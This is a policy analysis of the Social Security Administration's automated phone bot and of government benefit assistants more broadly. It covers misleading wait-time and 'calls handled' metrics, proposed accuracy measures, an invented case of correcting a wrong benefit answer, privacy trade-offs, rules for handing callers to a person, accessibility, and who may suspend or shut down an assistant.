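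An SSA spokesperson called the research "biased" and said service had already improved, according to Inquisitr's *Social Security Wait Times Have Doubled* (2026). The researchers found most of their interviewees through advocates' mailing lists, and more than half of the interviews came from two of ten regions, so the study can't show how common the problems are. It may also understate them, because claimants who call alone don't know which word will get them past the bot.

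SSA says automation answers simple questions and frees staff for complex ones. In October 2026 it reported that callers had waited an average of 5.6 minutes over the fiscal year, down from 28 minutes two years earlier. Every field office caller by then had an automated option, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History* (2026). The bot therefore reaches more callers than it did at launch. It may also work much better than in 2025, but outsiders have no figures to check this.

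### Harm from the bot and harm from staff cuts

SSA introduced the bot while its staff fell from about 57,000 to 51,400, so callers felt the effects of both changes at once. The inspector general's monthly figures help to separate those effects.

| Month in 2025 | Callers served | Average speed of answer | Staff available for the national number |
|---|---|---|---|
| April (bot launched) | 6.6 million | 16.7 minutes | 4,189 |
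| May | 5.1 million | 11.6 minutes | 4,099 |
| June | 4.9 million | 13.3 minutes | 4,052 |
| July | 5.3 million | 7.5 minutes | 5,032 |

The largest drop came in July, when SSA began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the national number. The bot had already been running for about three months. The bot may have contributed to the earlier drop in May, but far fewer people were also calling by then.

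Moving staff to the phones may have made service worse elsewhere. Field office employees don't do their normal work on days they answer the national number, and the auditors did not examine what happened to that work. The practice has grown since. *Social Security had about 25 million abandoned calls* (Foster, 2026) reports that SSA moved nearly 2,600 employees to support the national number in fiscal year 2026 and that the inspector general has still not reviewed the effect on field offices.

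Most of the harm Savin and colleagues describe has little to do with the bot. Their interviewees reported missed phone appointments, slow claims, wrong overpayment notices and the loss of experienced officials. New routing software also sent calls to field offices where staff could not see the whole file. "It's pretty easy to get a human on the line," one specialist said. "They just can't help you." SSA later gave all field offices access to every claim, though some interviewees said problems remained.

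Misunderstanding a caller, giving an irrelevant answer, hanging up and failing to transfer a call are the bot's failures, but how much they harm the caller depends on staffing. An irrelevant answer is a nuisance if a knowledgeable person picks up five minutes later, but it can cost someone a day's pay if the next step is a trip to a field office. SSA could measure the bot's own effect by randomly assigning some callers to a keypad menu instead, with the same staff behind both, and comparing the share of callers in each group whose problem was solved.

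### Why "calls handled" says little about help

SSA counts a call as handled by automation if the automated system served the caller and did not pass the call to an employee. A caller who hears the wrong answer and hangs up can apparently count as served. SSA separately counts callers who hang up before giving a response or completing a task. There were 3.8 million of them between May and September 2025.

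Suppose a widow asks whether she will lose her survivor's benefit if she remarries. The bot tells her about retirement benefits, and she hangs up. The next day the same thing happens. On the third day she says "agent", waits, and gets her answer from an employee. SSA would count three calls served, two of them by automation, even though she had only one question and didn't get an answer until the third day.

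The figure also covers more than the bot. Automation handled an average of almost 2.9 million calls a month in fiscal year 2025, although the bot did not exist for the first half of that year. In September, with the bot running, automation handled 1.6 million calls. Much of the annual total must therefore come from older self-service menus, or from SSA's practice of counting each automated response as a separate call, which it corrected in April 2025.

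The average speed of answer has a similar weakness, because a caller who accepts the first offer of a callback counts as having waited zero minutes. Employees handled about 72% of their calls that year through callbacks. In September, people who stayed on hold waited 19 minutes on average, and those who chose a callback waited 62. If 72 callers out of 100 count as zero and the other 28 wait 19 minutes, the average is about 5 minutes, much shorter than the typical wait in either group. SSA also cancels any callback it has not made by the end of the day, and the caller has to start again.

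SSA's satisfaction figure does not cover the bot. In its post-call survey, 87% of respondents said that the first contact had resolved their issue, but only callers who speak to an employee can take the survey. Callers who deal only with the bot can leave feedback on SSA's website, but few are likely to do so after a phone call.

### Better measures

Four measures would show much more about whether people got help.

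| Measure | How to collect it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions resolved correctly | Experts grade a random sample of conversations, and staff call back some of the people involved | People may be satisfied with a wrong answer |
| Repeat contacts | Count people who return about the same matter within 30 days, by any channel | Some people give up instead of returning |
| Abandoned claims | Find people who asked about a benefit or began a claim but never applied, and ask a sample why | Many stop for good reasons, such as not qualifying |
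| Time to reach a person | Measure from the first request for a person until someone who can open the file answers, including callbacks | An average hides the longest waits |

An agency should publish all four measures, because each is easy to improve at the expense of another. If a bot discourages people from calling again, repeat contacts fall but abandoned claims rise. Savin and colleagues cite an Urban Institute analysis that found disability applications fell by 7% in fiscal year 2025 and identified access problems as one possible cause. Without interviews with people who did not apply, nobody can say how much of the fall was due to phone service, staff cuts or something else.

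The agency should publish the median waiting time and the waiting time for the tenth of callers who waited longest. SSA had no median to give the auditors. It also didn't record its estimated waiting times for people who accepted callbacks, so it couldn't check whether they were accurate.

Definitions should stay the same from one report to the next. In July 2025 SSA removed most of its phone measures from its performance page. Its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, had told House lawmakers that the waiting times were "discouraging" and might put people off calling. In June and August 2026 SSA compared its backlog of disability claims with a 2024 peak of nearly 1.3 million, but in October it used a later 2024 figure of nearly 1.2 million, according to International Business Times UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (2026). Both comparisons showed a large improvement, although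 the backlog had grown from 853,000 to 911,000 over the summer.

### Correcting an error, step by step

In an invented case, a carer can earn up to £200 a week and still receive a benefit, and the limit rises to £210 at midnight on 6 April. The agency updates its main page on time, but an older page for employers still gives £200. That morning, a woman who earns £205 a week asks the agency's assistant whether she can claim. It finds the older page and tells her she earns too much. The assistant gives 10,000 answers a day on all subjects, and 40 of them now rely on the old limit.

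The log of each conversation needs to include the question, the answer, the time, the versions of the model and its instructions, and the text of the passages the search found, as it read at that moment. If the log holds only a link and the page is later corrected, an investigator will see the corrected version and may wrongly blame the model for an error that came from the page.

Random samples are good for estimating overall accuracy but poor at catching a new error quickly. If experts grade 200 randomly chosen answers from that day, there is about a 45% chance that they see none of the 40 wrong ones. On the day a rule changes, the agency should also grade every answer about the affected benefit. Grading 150 answers at five minutes each would take 12.5 hours, or most of a day for two people.

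SSA rules already require managers to listen to at least three calls a month for each employee on the national number, according to the inspector general's recommendations in AI Analytics' *Controls over the Social Security Administration’s National 800-number Service*. At September 2025 staffing and call volumes, that is roughly one call in 240. Applying the same rate to automated calls would mean grading about 6,700 a month, or only three if the bot were counted as one employee.

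Every answer should come with an easy way to report a mistake, and one office should receive all the reports. A single confirmed complaint should start a search for similar cases. For example, the carer's sister, who gets the same benefit, might know the new limit and report the wrong answer, which 39 other people probably also got that day.

Complaints can't replace sampling, because the woman who earns £205 has no reason to doubt the answer. She may even rate it highly because it was quick and clear. The people worst affected may never return. One benefits specialist told Savin and colleagues about two clients with chronic suicidal thoughts who were so overwhelmed by trying to reach SSA that they were ready to give up on their benefits. An agency learns about such people mainly from the organisations that help them, so it should meet those organisations regularly and pay outside testers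 to ask the assistant realistic questions.

The logged passages show whether the page, the search or the model caused the error. In this case the model followed its instructions, but the employers' page was out of date and the search ranked it above the main page.

New Zealand's government had the same problem when it piloted an assistant that answered only from selected government websites. Govt.nz reports that the assistant worked poorly when pages were outdated, inconsistent or badly structured. It sometimes used old or less reliable information when better content was available, because nobody had set rules for which sources should take priority. The team had compared seven language models and tested two extensively, and concluded that even the best AI could not make up for poor source material. This supports Escobar-Alava's wish to clean up SSA's policy data before launch.

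An unexpected benefit of the New Zealand pilot was that the assistant also flagged duplicate, outdated and contradictory pages. An agency could use an assistant to find such pages before releasing it to the public. In the carer's case, a search for every page that mentions the £200 limit would have found the employers' page in March.

The agency should correct the employers' page and make the search rank the main page above it. Adding a line to the model's instructions saying that the limit is £210 would be faster, but it would cause the same error next April, when the limit rises again. The agency should then ask the assistant about earnings of £199, £205, £210 and £211, and rerun its questions on other benefits that use the same pages.

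If the error lasted three days, about 120 conversations contain it. The agency should search the logs for answers that used the outdated page, because a search for "£200" would miss answers such as "you earn too much". It should contact everyone it can reach from those conversations, including people who didn't mention their earnings. It should explain what was wrong, give the correct rule, and say how to claim now and whether it will backdate the claim. Without backdating, the person may still lose money.

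### Telling people without tracking them

To tell people about an error, an agency needs a way to contact them, which reduces their privacy. Questions about benefits reveal illness, pregnancy, debt and separation. Savin and colleagues also found that advocates worried SSA would share immigrant families' data with immigration enforcement. People with the most sensitive problems may not ask an assistant questions if they fear it identifies them.

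GOV.UK Chat keeps a user's history for 90 days and the logs for 12 months. These limits protect users reasonably well but restrict how the Government Digital Service (GDS) can correct a mistake.

| When GDS finds the error | What it could do |
|---|---|
| Within 90 days | Add a correction to the affected conversations and show an alert in the app |
| After 90 days but within 12 months | Count the affected conversations, but it may have no history in which to post a correction |
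| After 12 months | Publish a general notice |

In the first case, GDS might not need to know who anyone is. The app already groups each person's questions under a code, so GDS could send the correction to the conversation instead of a named person. GDS does not seem to have said whether it can or plans to do this.

Letting people leave an email address or phone number for corrections only, which the agency would store apart from their questions and delete after a fixed time, would be better than keeping everyone's questions for longer, which exposes all users to help a few. That contact detail would be more useful than a longer log to a widow who finds out two years later that she could have claimed. An agency that saves no conversations, as with America.gov, can only publish a notice and hope that the people affected see it.

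Correction messages also have to look different from scams. Criminals often pretend to be from Social Security, and a message about missed benefits is the kind of thing they would send. A genuine correction should not ask for personal details, and should tell people to sign in as usual or call the number they already know.

### When a person must take over

An assistant should hand the conversation to a person if:

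- the user asks for one, in any words, even once
- it has twice failed to understand the question
- the question is about the user's own claim, a stopped payment or a debt
- a deadline is close, or a wrong answer could cost the user a benefit
- the user mentions suicide, violence, or having no money for food or shelter.

The last case can't wait in a normal queue. For the others, a California law is a useful benchmark. From January 2027, state residents will have the right to reach a human customer service agent within 15 minutes of asking, or at a scheduled time within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). The law would not normally bind a federal agency such as SSA, but SSA could adopt the same limit. To meet it, SSA would at least have to stop cancelling callbacks at the end of the day.

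Handing a caller over to an official helps only if the official can solve the problem. The official should see the conversation so far, so that the caller doesn't have to start again, and should be able to open the caller's file and act on it. The assistant should never end a call just because it has given an answer. It should ask whether the answer helped and, if the caller is silent, offer to transfer them to a person, since they may be confused, looking for a document or unable to speak clearly.

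A voice bot can shut disabled people out. One specialist in the interview study had a client with a speech disability who came to her office for help because the bot could not understand him. A keypad menu would let such callers through, and a text channel would help many deaf people. The bot can understand other callers, but they don't know what to ask. Dama said many clients with mental health or cognitive problems need a trained person to help them get to the point. Savin and colleagues recommend that callers be able to bypass the bot and choose a traditional menu or live staff. SSA could record this preference once, with the caller's consent, so that a person with a speech disability doesn't have to struggle with the bot on every call.

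Long waits are harder on poor callers too, since many have prepaid phones with limited minutes. Callbacks help them, but not if they have to borrow a phone.

People who speak other languages need the same ways to reach a person, with an interpreter. In 2025 SSA said it would expand the bot's language support, while Warren said the bot had made it nearly impossible for callers who needed a translator or a sign language interpreter to get help by phone. An agency should grade its bot separately in each language, since an overall score can hide errors in a language that few callers use. The graders should know both the language and the benefit rules. Until the bot passes in a language, callers who use that language should go straight to a person.

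### Who may switch it off?

Switching off a whole assistant can also do harm. In September 2025, sending all of SSA's automated calls to employees would have increased the number of calls they handled by nearly half. An agency should therefore be able to suspend the assistant's answers on one subject at a time, such as the carers' earnings limit, and show a link to the correct page and a phone number instead.

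A duty officer should have the power to do this immediately, including at night and at weekends, without asking a minister or the supplier. The department responsible for a rule should also be able to demand it, because its experts may spot the error first. Only the senior official accountable for the assistant should decide on a full shutdown. A full shutdown needs a plan for extra phone staff.

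The agency should decide before launch what would trigger a partial suspension or a full shutdown. One confirmed wrong answer that could cost people a payment might be enough to stop the assistant answering questions on that subject. A full shutdown might follow if the assistant leaks personal data or makes serious errors in several subjects at once. Restarting should be harder than stopping, and a rule expert who did not build the assistant should have to approve the retest, because the team that runs it will be under pressure to bring its performance figures back up.
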